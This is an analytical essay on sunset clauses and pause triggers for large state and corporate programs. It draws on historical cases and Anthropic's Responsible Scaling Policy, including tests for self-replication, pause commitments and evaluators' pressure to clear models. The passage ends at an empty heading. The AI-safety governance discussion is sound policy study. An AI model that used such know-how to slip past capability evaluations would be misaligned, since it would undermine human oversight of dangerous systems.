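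Foreigners could see much of the project. MITI presented its plans at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981, invited Britain to take part, and later offered foreign companies free use of the patents and copyrights. But using the results was harder. Haridi and Sundström write in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that most of the software ran only on ICOT's own special machines, which effectively shut out other researchers. ICOT gave some machines to outside institutes, which made little effective use of them.

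### The alarm abroad

By the end of 1984, rivals had started four large programs at least partly in response.

| Program | Who ran it | Dates | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | US companies | Opened in 1983 | $300 million over eight years |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | US Defense Department | 1983–1993 | $1 billion |
| Alvey | British government | 1984–1990 | About £350 million, including industry's share |
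| ESPRIT, first phase | European Commission | 1984–1988 | About 1.5 billion European currency units, including industry's share |

American companies were the first to respond. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at MIT, heard about the Japanese plan and, in his words, "got on the horn and started screaming". Partly because of him, the chairman of Control Data called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Florida early in 1982, which led to the creation of MCC. Companies that funded part of MCC's research had exclusive use of the resulting patents for three years, which made MCC less open than the Japanese project.

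*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002) gives the fullest account of the U.S. government's response. Roland and Shiman began the history under contract to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, and finished it after the funding ran out. In September 1982 Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office, proposed spending $648–730 million over six years on faster chips, new kinds of computer and artificial intelligence. He justified the proposal by pointing to Japan. He noted that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology and concluded that they wanted to lead the whole field by the 1990s.

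Congress was easily persuaded. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher who had just co-written a book about the threat from Japan, told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing". In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". He reminded its director, Robert Cooper, of what Japan had done to the American car industry. Cooper was asking for $50 million for the first year, and Battista told him to spend substantially more. President Reagan signed the funding into law that December.

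European officials drew similar conclusions, and the Alvey and ESPRIT programs followed. Treleaven recalls in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that the government delegations left the Tokyo conference with two main beliefs: that Japan had a fundamentally better way to organize industrial research, and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products.

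All these people based their arguments on what Japan hoped to achieve, not on how long the project would last. The schedule may even have made the project seem more threatening. Kahn pointed out that Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade, so ten years probably seemed about long enough to do it again.

The people who warned about the Japanese project also stood to gain from the alarm. Feigenbaum had long received DARPA money, and he recommended DARPA to Congress as part of the answer. Cooper and Kahn visited Japan and came back thinking that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. Cooper used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said later, admitting that he did so "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. A clearer end date would not have reassured him, because he wasn't worried. It might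 have given a skeptical legislator an argument against him, but Congress was more frightened of Japan than he was.

Strategic Computing had other causes besides Japan. Kahn and his colleagues thought the technology was ready for rapid progress, and Reagan was raising military spending to compete with the Soviet Union. By Kahn's draft of May 1983, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the threat. The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), presented the program as a way to solve critical problems in defense. DARPA would probably have asked for more computing money without the Fifth Generation, though it might have received less.

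The Fifth Generation project provides little evidence for or against the argument that a conditional halt reassures rivals, because the assurance game depends on mutual restraint and MITI never offered any. It limited how long it would fund the project but not how far the project could go, and it proposed to share the results rather than to slow down if others did. The case does count against a weaker claim, that rivals will relax about a program because it is civilian, fairly open and due to end.

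### Engineers on loan

ICOT borrowed its staff from companies, which helped it avoid a problem that critics expect in cancellable programs, that good people will avoid jobs that may soon disappear. Fuchi wanted a young team, and eight Japanese companies lent him about 40 researchers at the start. Ishikawa says the project had around 100 young engineers. They came for limited terms and had employers to go back to, in a country where large companies offered employment for life, so the end of the project threatened few careers.

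The companies also took little risk, because lending an engineer did not commit them to using what that engineer built. By June 1992, according to a *New York Times* article that Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the project had failed to produce technology that the Japanese computer industry wanted.

Tick (1992), who had worked alongside ICOT's staff, judged in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that the institute had trained a generation of engineers who would be better at managing research. It had brought together people from competing companies, connected them to university professors, and given them email, which was rare in Japanese corporate research in the early 1980s. Several of them then left the companies that had lent them, for other companies or for universities. This created a talent problem for the lending companies, and Tick thought it caught some of them by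 surprise. He attributed the moves partly to wider changes in Japanese working life, and gave no count beyond "several, not a few".

The Fifth Generation project's fixed end seems to have done less harm than the turnover of leaders at Strategic Computing, which had a new boss every two years. Cooper had decided at the outset to stay for exactly four years. He, Kahn and Lynn Conway, whom he had put in charge of carrying out the plan, all left within months of one another in 1985. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the program, none of which lasted long, and they think the turnover alone was enough to disrupt it. Fuchi, by contrast, was still head of the Fifth Generation project in 1992.

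### Whether anyone waited for 1992

There is no sign that any government or large company held back until the Japanese project ended. The four rival programs were all under way about eight years before then. A rival that waited until 1992 could expect to face a stronger competitor, because that was when the prototype was due, whereas the date announced in Afghanistan was when the Americans would start to leave. The companies that had lent engineers to ICOT would also still be selling computers.

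Racing was also cheap for the United States and useful whatever Japan did, and an end date hardly matters to a rival in that position. The $50 million that Cooper wanted for the first year was a tiny part of the US defense budget, and the Pentagon could use better chips and software even if the Fifth Generation came to nothing.

The project's end date also slipped. The *FGCS Digital Archive* lists eleven fiscal years, from 1982 to 1992, and then a two-year follow-up. The follow-up, which Kahaner (1993) described in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* for the US Navy's research office in Tokyo, was mainly meant to spread the results, so it was hardly a new round of competition. Still, a rival that had planned around a ten-year project would have been wrong by up to three years.

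DARPA's Strategic Computing program ended on June 30, 1993, three months after the main Japanese project, but Japan had little to do with its ending. Deficit cuts in 1986 and 1987 reduced the program's funding. Its work on new computer designs got $24 million in 1986 instead of the $40 million its manager had hoped for. The AI research then disappointed DARPA's managers. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, compared the pursuit of machine intelligence to rowing to the moon, which no number of galley slaves could do. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. DARPA turned to very fast computers for scientific problems such as weather prediction, and in 1991 Congress passed a law to support them.

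The American program's approaching end date does seem to have made it more modest and more useful. *Strategic computing at DARPA*, an early assessment, had called it an ambitious and perhaps overscheduled ten-year initiative. As 1993 approached, its managers could expect someone to ask what the money had bought. Roland and Shiman think this is why Barry Boehm, who ran the computing office from late 1989, chose small, realistic projects with clear goals. One was a tool for planning military transport, which the army used in 1990 to help move a corps from Germany to the Persian Gulf.

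But nobody carried out the review that Boehm was apparently preparing for. DARPA let the program lapse without announcing that it had failed to produce intelligent machines, and Congress did not ask. Roland had to file a freedom of information request to learn what the program had cost. The Japanese project closed in public, with a workshop where foreign computer scientists discussed what it had achieved. The evaluators were not neutral, since some had worked with ICOT for years, but their reports are still available and include complaints.

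### The results and their bearing on current programs

"Ten years ago we faced criticism of being too reckless," Fuchi told the *New York Times* in 1992, adding that people at home and abroad now criticized the project for missing its grand goals. ICOT had built working parallel machines and a large body of software and had advanced the theory of logic programming, but it had not built a computer that ordinary customers would buy. MITI was giving the software away to anyone who wanted it.

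The newspaper's explanation was that Japan had kept to an approach that looked wise in 1982 while the computer industry moved in a different direction. That seems right. MITI had set the project's length in advance and divided the work into stages, which gave it two natural points to reconsider, but it kept logic programming through both. An end date limits how long a government can go on making a mistake, but correcting the mistake requires a review that can change the program's direction.

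DARPA also didn't achieve machine intelligence, although it changed course several times and spent more than twice as much as MITI. But it helped make parallel computers practical, and its speech recognition projects met or exceeded their targets. According to Roland and Shiman, the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade, though they credit much of this to private companies and other programs.

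Favorable assessments of the Fifth Generation emphasized people and institutions more than machines. The *New York Times* thought the project had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. Treleaven stressed its effect on Europe, where companies and universities had rarely worked together before. Joint research became the normal way to spend public money there, and his own university came to work more closely with Philips, Siemens and Thomson than with any British company. If he is right, Japan's competitors gained much of the benefit by copying how Japan organized research.

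Japan was an American ally, and its project threatened other countries' market shares rather than their security. Nothing ICOT could plausibly have finished by 1992 would have let Japan coerce another country. Rivals ignored the project's fixed end even with so little at stake, so a fixed end is unlikely to do much to reassure the rivals of a program such as the US Genesis Mission if they fear for their security.

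Japan's rivals did not wait for its project to end, but this is a less reliable guide to what a rival would do today. Keeping up with Japan cost the United States about $100 million a year, which it could easily afford. Keeping up with the leading AI developers now costs many times that, and a poorer rival might well be tempted to save its money if it believed that the program ahead of it would soon close. However, it would have to trust the announced end date, and MITI's project ran past its planned end.

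## How companies and scientists respond to programs that may end

ICOT's engineers could go back to the companies that had lent them, but most people and firms that join a government program have no similar fallback. A company may be left with equipment it can't use elsewhere, and a scientist may have to look for work at the same time as hundreds of colleagues. Critics of cancellable programs predict that these risks will keep the best companies and scientists away. The American record on such programs includes a tax credit for wind power that kept expiring, a NASA program that could drop companies that fell behind, and a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled during construction.

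### A tax credit that kept expiring

Since 1994, owners of new American wind farms have been able to claim a federal tax credit for the electricity each farm produces in its first ten years. For a long time, a farm qualified only if it was running before a deadline. Wiser, Bolinger and Barbose (2007), in *Using the Federal Production Tax Credit to Build a Durable Market*, list three times that Congress let the deadline pass and then renewed the credit, after gaps of six, two and nine months. Each renewal also covered the gap, but developers could not count on that. The credit lapsed again at the end of 2012, and Congress renewed it on New Year's Day.

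The figures for the first three lapses come from the American Wind Energy Association's *Annual Wind Industry Report* (2009), and those for the last from Utility Dive.

| Deadline | Capacity added in the deadline year (megawatts) | Capacity added in the next year | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1999 | 659 | 67 | 90% |
| End of 2001 | 1,694 | 412 | 76% |
| End of 2003 | 1,672 | 372 | 78% |
| End of 2012 | 13,128 | 1,087 | 92% |

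The slumps in the table exaggerate how much investors pulled back when the credit became doubtful, because developers hurried to finish projects before each deadline. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Wind industry installs almost 5,300 MW of capacity in December* (2013) reports that about 40% of the capacity added in 2012 started operating in December. Some of those wind farms would otherwise have opened in 2013, so the rush both raised the 2012 figure and lowered the 2013 one.

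Averaging each good year with the bad one after it removes most of this effect. Developers added about 1,050 megawatts a year in 2001–2002 and 1,020 in 2003–2004, so the industry had stopped growing. In 2005–2006, when Congress renewed the credit before it ran out, the average rose to about 2,440. This suggests that the lapses did some harm, although rising fuel prices and new state requirements for renewable power also helped the industry in the later years.

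The slump of 2013 is harder to interpret because analysts had expected a steep fall whether or not Congress extended the credit. In the summer of 2012, *U.S. Renewable Electricity* (Brown, 2012), a report for Congress, collected forecasts of 10,000 to 12,000 megawatts for 2012. The forecasts for 2013 ranged from 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts if the credit expired and from 2,000 to 4,000 if Congress extended it. Analysts expected the fall partly because developers had brought projects forward and partly because they had already cut their orders while they waited for Congress.

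When Congress renewed the credit, it also changed the rules so that a wind farm only had to be under construction by the end of 2013, not finished. Developers therefore had no reason to rush to finish. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Wind power capacity additions expected to increase in last quarter of 2014* (2014) lists this change and the late renewal as causes of the drop. Developers added 4,854 megawatts in 2014.

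Another rush came in 2026. The credits were supposed to last until 2032, but a 2025 law ended them for wind and solar projects not under construction by July 4, 2026. The Department of Energy celebrated the deadline in *Secretary Wright Applauds End of New Federal Wind and Solar Subsidies* (2026). Between April and June, orders for wind turbines reached their highest level in three years, according to Marketplace's *Wind energy projects boom as developers race to meet shorter deadlines* (2026). AI data centers' demand for electricity also contributed to the increase. Companies will evidently invest in a program that is about to end if they can collect their reward first, but the same article describes the outlook after 2027 as uncertain.

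### Why developers waited

Barradale argues in *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment* that uncertainty about the tax credit was enough to stop wind farms from being built during the gaps, even where wind power was profitable without the credit. Most developers sold their electricity to a utility under a contract of about 20 years, and banks would not lend until both sides had signed.

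Suppose it costs 5 cents to produce a unit of electricity and the credit is worth 2 cents. If the credit is certain, the developer can accept 3 cents from the utility. If the credit is gone for good, the developer needs 5 cents, and the two can still agree if wind power is worth that much to the utility. But if Congress may or may not renew the credit, the bank assumes it won't, so the developer has to ask for 5 cents. The utility won't pay more than 3, because the developer would keep the extra 2 cents if Congress did renew, so both do better to wait.

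The argument holds only if utilities had enough bargaining power to capture the credit, and some evidence suggests they did. When one utility asked for bids in early 2005 with and without the credit, the two sets of prices differed by exactly the credit's value. Barradale also surveyed people who had attended wind energy conferences. Fewer than 10% of the roughly 300 who answered thought a permanent end to the credit would stop all new projects. On average, they expected a third as many projects nationwide as with the credit, and developers expected to keep 42% of their own projects. Only 8–9% of those invited responded, and respondents did not have to act on their answers. Even so, the expected loss of about two-thirds is smaller than the falls of 76% to 92% that followed the lapses.

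Wiser and colleagues similarly argue in a footnote that developers probably expected Congress to renew the credit each time and waited, so the slumps might have been milder if everyone had believed the credit was gone.

A contract with two prices, one if Congress renewed the credit and one if it let the credit expire, would have broken the deadlock. Barradale found that utilities avoided such contracts, partly because they did not want to show Congress what they would do without the credit. A government that wants partners for an AI program with a sunset clause could ask them to quote one price for a renewed program and another for an expired one, so that neither side has to wait for the vote.

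### Factories and research

A wind farm takes a year or two to develop, and once it qualifies, its owner can rely on the credit for ten years. A turbine factory needs customers for much longer than that. Wiser and colleagues thought the repeated lapses had discouraged companies from building factories in the United States, raised costs, and cut private research that could not pay off within one or two years.

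Wiser and colleagues asked 12 companies what a ten-year extension would do. The companies typically answered that the share of a wind project's cost spent on American-made goods would rise from about 30% to over 70%, and that the cost of building a wind farm would fall by 15–20%. The researchers acknowledge that these companies stood to gain from an extension.

Congress kept the credit in force from late 2004 to the end of 2012 with only short extensions, but companies still built factories. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Production Tax Credit for Renewable Energy* (2008, updated 2015) reports that American factories made 70% of the turbines and parts installed in the country, up from 20% in 2006–2007. Companies seem to have responded to the growing market and to renewals that arrived on time, without needing a long guarantee.

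The Kansas City Fed's *The Cycles of Wind Power Development* describes how factories in the Great Plains and nearby states still lost orders before the 2012 deadline and cut staff and working hours. The law lapsed for only one day, but the disruption to employment lasted much longer because most factories were cautious about recalling workers after the renewal.

The same split would probably occur with an AI program. Companies would still sell it chips and computing time, perhaps faster as the end date approached. Investors would be less willing to fund a chip factory or a power station for it unless the owner could count on other customers.

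### NASA's commercial cargo program

NASA planned to retire the Space Shuttle, and in 2006 it began paying private companies to develop spacecraft to carry cargo to the International Space Station. The program, Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS), had a budget of $500 million, far too little to pay for even one complete system in the usual way. Each company had to raise much of the money itself, so NASA hired a venture capitalist, Alan Marty, to help assess the bidders. He told NASA's engineers that a company's ability to raise money mattered even more than its technical skill.

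According to NASA's history of the program, the agency paid companies fixed amounts only after they completed agreed milestones, and the companies covered any cost overruns. Some early milestones required a company to show that it had raised private money. If a company missed one of these milestones, NASA could leave before spending much, which the history calls an "exit ramp".

NASA limited its own right to end COTS agreements to encourage private investment. Its ordinary contracts often let the government end the work for any reason, but NASA could end a COTS agreement only with the company's consent, if the company failed to perform, or for reasons beyond NASA's control. NASA also let companies keep most of the rights to their inventions and sell flights to other customers.

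This did not protect companies if Congress failed to provide the money, which counted as a reason beyond NASA's control. NASA's *Space Act Agreement* with the company Rocketplane Kistler also limited the government's liability to the funds it committed each year and allowed NASA to sign similar deals with competitors.

About 20 companies applied under these terms. NASA chose SpaceX, which had not yet reached orbit, and Rocketplane Kistler, which was developing a reusable rocket. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise enough private money and missed a milestone in May 2007. NASA sent it a formal notice in early September and announced on October 18 that it was ending the agreement. Satellite Today (2007) reported that bidding for the remaining $174.7 million would open four days later and that companies would have 30 days to respond. NASA had paid Rocketplane Kistler about $32 million, or 6%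 of the program's original budget.

In February 2008 NASA chose Orbital Sciences, an established maker of rockets and satellites, to replace a partner it had just dropped. In December it promised SpaceX and Orbital a total of $3.5 billion for 20 cargo flights, before either had sent a spacecraft to the space station. SpaceX first delivered cargo in 2012 and Orbital in 2013. SpaceX had put more than $450 million of its own money into its rocket and capsule, alongside $396 million from NASA. Orbital had also invested more than the $288 million it received from NASA.

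### Why the risk of removal did not keep companies away

A company could judge whether it was likely to meet its milestones, but it had much less control over an election or a budget dispute. The threat of removal therefore mainly discouraged companies that doubted their own plans, which was useful to NASA. A strong company could even welcome the threat, because a competitor's failure freed money for others, which is how Orbital got its place.

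The payments also limited how much a company could lose. GAO, the agency that audits federal spending for Congress, found in 2009 that the vast majority of the program's spending had gone to milestone payments. After each payment, the company had NASA's money and its own designs, and it could sell flights to other customers. If Congress had closed the program halfway, SpaceX would still have owned a mostly developed rocket that satellite operators wanted.

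The program is weaker evidence about investors. Rocketplane Kistler needed hundreds of millions of dollars from investors who had no promise that NASA would buy any flights after the demonstrations. Some may have declined to invest for that reason, although SpaceX, whose founder was rich, raised money under the same terms. Orbital signed its agreement ten months before NASA awarded the cargo contracts, but it could see that the Shuttle was about to retire and that the station would need supplies.

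A government could copy much of this for AI by paying several companies for tested results and replacing those that fall behind. The other customers' role would be harder to copy if the program's purpose were secret, or if a termination trigger also barred the company from selling what it had built.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

Milestones can remove one weak company while the program continues, but Congress can also end the whole program. In 1987 President Reagan approved the Superconducting Super Collider, a machine that would smash protons together in an 87-kilometer underground ring south of Dallas. Its collisions would have had nearly three times the design energy of the Large Hadron Collider, which European physicists later built near Geneva. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993. By the time Congress ended the project that October,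 it had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometers of tunnel.

About 2,000 people worked at the laboratory at the time. They had joined a project that depended on a new vote every year, and many stayed after June 1992, when the House of Representatives voted 232 to 181 to end it and only the Senate saved it. The laboratory could still hire despite the risk of cancellation. One advantage was that no other planned machine offered such high energies, and a leading AI program might attract people in a similar way.

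The cancellation hurt careers more than the risk of cancellation had hurt recruitment. Congress set aside $640 million to close the project, which paid for contracts and severance but could not create 2,000 similar jobs. Some physicists moved to universities or older laboratories such as Fermilab, near Chicago, and others left the field for software companies and banks. Many who had planned to use the collider's detectors joined the European project, which eventually involved more than a thousand American scientists.

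CERN, the European laboratory in Geneva, approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994 and found the Higgs boson with it in 2012. By continuing after its American competitor was cancelled, CERN made the main discovery and gained some of the competitor's staff, whereas Britain and France had gained little from outlasting the American supersonic airliner. CERN had planned its machine before the cancellation, so it was not simply waiting for its competitor to stop. The United States shared in the discovery because particle physicists publish their results and work across borders, which a rival AI program might not allow.

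### Foreign money and later trust

The US government expected other countries to contribute $1.7 billion to the Super Collider. India promised $50 million. Officials hoped that Japan would give the most, but it never committed. Members of Congress wanted foreign money as proof that the project deserved support, but a foreign government could lose its contribution if Congress withdrew, so each side had a reason to wait for the other.

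Doubts about Congress were one of several obstacles to finding foreign partners for the collider. Reagan's government had presented it as a way to restore American leadership in physics, and sought partners seriously only after choosing the design and the site. European governments were also already paying for CERN. Japan might have joined if the budget had been more secure, but European governments probably would not have.

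The cancellation did not end scientific cooperation with the United States. In 1997 CERN accepted an American offer of $531 million toward the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors, and the United States delivered it. Twenty years later Britain promised £65 million for a neutrino experiment based at Fermilab and in South Dakota. CERN also agreed to supply equipment for the experiment, which was CERN's first such investment outside Europe.

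ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, gives more reason for distrust. Congress pulled the United States out of the project in the late 1990s, and the country rejoined in 2003. The treaty the partners signed in 2006 bars them from leaving for the first ten years, and a country that leaves later still owes its share of the construction costs. Yet within months of the treaty taking effect, Congress cut that year's American contribution from a planned $160 million to about $11 million. The partners kept the United States in the project and accepted the delay.

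None of these cases isolates the effect of the Super Collider's cancellation, because other governments had many chances to learn how Congress behaves. They seem to have adapted by supplying equipment instead of cash, building the most important machines elsewhere, and writing stricter exit terms. A government that wants allies to pay for part of its AI program should expect similar demands.

### Cancelled research grants in 2025 and 2026

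In 2025 the Trump administration unexpectedly ended thousands of research grants early, often because it objected to the subject. That March the journal *Nature* asked its readers whether the changes in American science had made them consider leaving the country. Of the about 1,600 scientists who answered, 75% said yes, as did 79% of the 690 postgraduate researchers among them.

Such polls overstate how many scientists will move, because worried people are more likely to answer them and considering a move requires no commitment. Behavior changed less, though still noticeably. On *Nature*'s own jobs site, scientists in the United States sent 32% more applications for posts abroad in the first three months of 2025 than a year earlier. Not everyone who applies will leave, and some applicants were probably reacting to immigration policy or politics in general.

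The uncertainty continued into 2026, even as money for AI grew. At a hearing in July, the president's science adviser promised $5 billion for AI in science as part of the Genesis Mission, but said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Lawmakers asked him about nearly $1 billion in grants that the National Science Foundation was holding up. Thousands of scientists had objected to a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which projects receive money.

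The government stopped these scientists' grants even though the grants had no written conditions for stopping. The scientists could not have prevented this by doing better work, whereas a company in the COTS program could usually avoid being stopped that way. The episode supports the claim that fear of cancellation drives talent away, but it is a poor argument against publishing conditions for stopping. A researcher choosing between two employers might well prefer the one that says in advance when it would end her project, provided she trusts it not to end the project for other reasons.

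### Protections for partners and staff

A government can keep the power to stop a program and still protect those who would lose if it ended. The firm in the earlier example buys $100 million of equipment and makes $50 million if the program lasts five years, but loses $10 million if it ends after three. If the firm could safely make $30 million elsewhere and sees a 40% chance of an early end, it expects only $26 million from the program and stays out.

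Now the government promises a termination payment of $40 million, the cost of the equipment's two unused years. If the program ends early, the firm makes $30 million, as much as it would have made elsewhere, so it can join without guessing what the legislature will do. The government pays nothing extra if the program runs its full term, whereas a higher price would cost it money in every case.

Under ordinary US contracts, a company whose work is ended for the government's convenience recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on the work it has already done, but not the profit it expected to make later. If the payment also covered future profits, stopping could cost the government nearly as much as continuing. The government should set the amount in advance, since the Concorde treaty kept Britain in the project partly because nobody knew what leaving would cost.

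Multiyear funding protects partners from the annual budget vote. Congress gave wind farms a ten-year tax credit, but city-owned utilities pay no income tax, so it created a cash subsidy of similar value for them that needed new funding every year. Barradale notes that investors treated the tax credit as certain once a wind farm was running, while financiers rarely included the cash subsidy in their calculations. An AI program could likewise commit multiyear funding to each stage it approves and leave only later stages open to cancellation.

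Guaranteed purchases, as in NASA's cargo contracts, assure a company of a customer if it succeeds. In AI, the guarantee could cover a different use of the same equipment. A government might promise to rent a data center for weather forecasting or medical research if a trigger stops the training of more powerful models. This would protect the owner while still halting the dangerous work. A rival would need some way to check that the computers had switched to the new use.

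Guaranteed reassignment protects staff if a program ends, much as a termination payment protects a firm. The program could promise every researcher two years' salary and a post in a related field, such as testing existing systems or defending them against attack. For 500 researchers at $400,000 a year each, the salaries would cost $400 million. The promise would also keep the team together and so shorten the restart time, as underground testing did for American weapons scientists after 1963.

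These protections affect a rival's judgment in different ways. A large termination payment makes it expensive for the government to stop the program, so the rival has less hope of outlasting it but also less reason to believe an offer to halt it. Staff guarantees make a halt easier to accept at home, but the rival may worry that an intact team could resume work within weeks. A government that mainly wants to reassure its rival may have to accept a longer restart time and a greater risk of losing good people.

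### AI employees paid in shares

Staff at private AI companies have another reason to resist a stop, because they often receive much of their pay in shares. Suppose a researcher holds $4 million in shares and a pause in developing new models cuts their value by 40%. She loses $1.6 million, even if she thinks the pause is right. If a competitor keeps developing new models, she can also join it and receive new shares there.

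A company that expects employees to leave if it pauses has a reason never to pause. Those with the most to lose from a pause build its most advanced models, and the company will need them again when the pause ends. Their departure could also defeat the purpose of the pause. They would take their skills and some of the company's methods to competitors that may be less careful, so a company that paused alone might speed up the rest of the industry.

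In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Their motives included loyalty to Altman, but a planned sale of employees' shares at a high price was also in doubt. A board that announced an unpopular pause could face a similar revolt.

One proposed remedy is to pay staff mainly in cash, which keeps its value if development stops. Companies could also buy back shares employees already hold. This is easiest well before a pause, while investors are still optimistic. A company that waits until the danger is obvious will have to find the cash just as its prospects worsen. Young companies would struggle to do it at all, because they pay in shares partly to save cash.

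Other proposals would have a company warn its staff early, give each of them a second role to take up during a pause, and move most researchers to safety work. Software companies often reorganize large teams, and the people who run servers or prepare data could keep doing much the same work. Specialists in training new models would find the change harder, and their new projects are difficult to plan without knowing what danger will cause the pause. Several years of paid leave might keep some of these specialists from joining competitors, but California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from working for a competitor after they quit.

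An employee who owns shares in an AI company and expects a serious accident has a financial reason to support a pause, because the accident could destroy the company's value. A company can also keep selling its existing models while it stops training new ones, which limits the fall in its share price. If a law or an agreement stops all the leading companies at once, none loses ground to the others, and a researcher who wants to keep building more powerful models has few places to go.

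## Anthropic's promise to pause and the 2026 calls for slower AI development

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, adopted a termination trigger for its own work in September 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. The trigger never stopped any work in those 29 months. The case still matters because Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when it expected the promise to become burdensome, and its staff have explained why in unusual detail.

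### The pledge of 2023

Anthropic's (2023) Responsible Scaling Policy sorted AI models into safety levels, much as the US government does for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it passed half of a set of tests of its ability to operate and copy itself without human help. Each higher level required tighter security and stricter limits on use. Anthropic said it would pause if its models outgrew its ability to meet those requirements.

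Anthropic promised to test its models every three months, and also whenever their "effective compute" had grown fourfold. This measure counts better training methods as well as more computing power. The tests had to detect danger early. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, for example, the tests should give a warning at 100. A model that passed at 99 units would face its next test by 396, well short of 600.

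If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training before studying the risk. It could resume once it had either shown that the test was too cautious or put the safeguards in place. If the model was already past the dangerous level, staff would lock away its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

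The company made all these decisions itself, and nobody outside it could order a pause. An employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the policy, and the board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern Anthropic. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep its existing models available to customers during one.

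The first version made little allowance for competitors. Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make dangerous models of its own acceptable. It would loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as reckless development by a rogue state. Anthropic said in its announcement that it hoped other companies would adopt the same standard and compete to solve safety problems.

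The second version of the policy soon widened the exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government. Yet the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which made the promise seem much firmer than it was.

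### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on February 24, 2026. It turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and required Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. An appendix lists Anthropic's commitments for responding to competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which then meant models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

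| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
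| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is much better and would cost Anthropic no more | To try hard to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The new policy also changed what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the 2023 policy, a warning stopped training until staff had worked out what it meant. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack enough information. A competitor that hides its progress makes this evidence harder to get, and without it the appendix does not require Anthropic to delay.

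Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, includes a sentence added in April that says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. This allows a pause but doesn't require one. Anthropic described the April changes as mostly clarifications.

Anthropic also rewrote the definition of "highly capable" in April and again in July. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. The threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress steady by making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Since it needed three definitions in five months, it would have had trouble running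 a strict trigger based on any of them.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic argued mainly that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes the interview, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously. Semafor noted that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

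But as Anthropic wrote in version 3.0, the situation it feared had not arisen, though it looked likely enough to prepare for. Competition therefore made the promise hard to keep mainly because of what Anthropic expected to happen.

A second reason was that the thresholds proved unclear. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. In May 2025 the company adopted its level 3 safeguards as a precaution, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that they had been necessary.

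Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a third reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought its models could well cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required security good enough to stop state-backed thieves. Karnofsky thought the company could achieve that in time only by pausing, perhaps for years. Everyone involved knew that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models had not crossed the thresholds, although he does not think his colleagues made unreasonable judgments.

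This problem could easily affect a government, even without competition. The people who know most about whether an AI system has become dangerous usually work for the program that would have to stop. If the required stop is harsher, they have a stronger reason to interpret doubtful results favorably. Outside testers would feel less pressure, though they too would know how many jobs depended on their findings.

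### Whether the pledge worked

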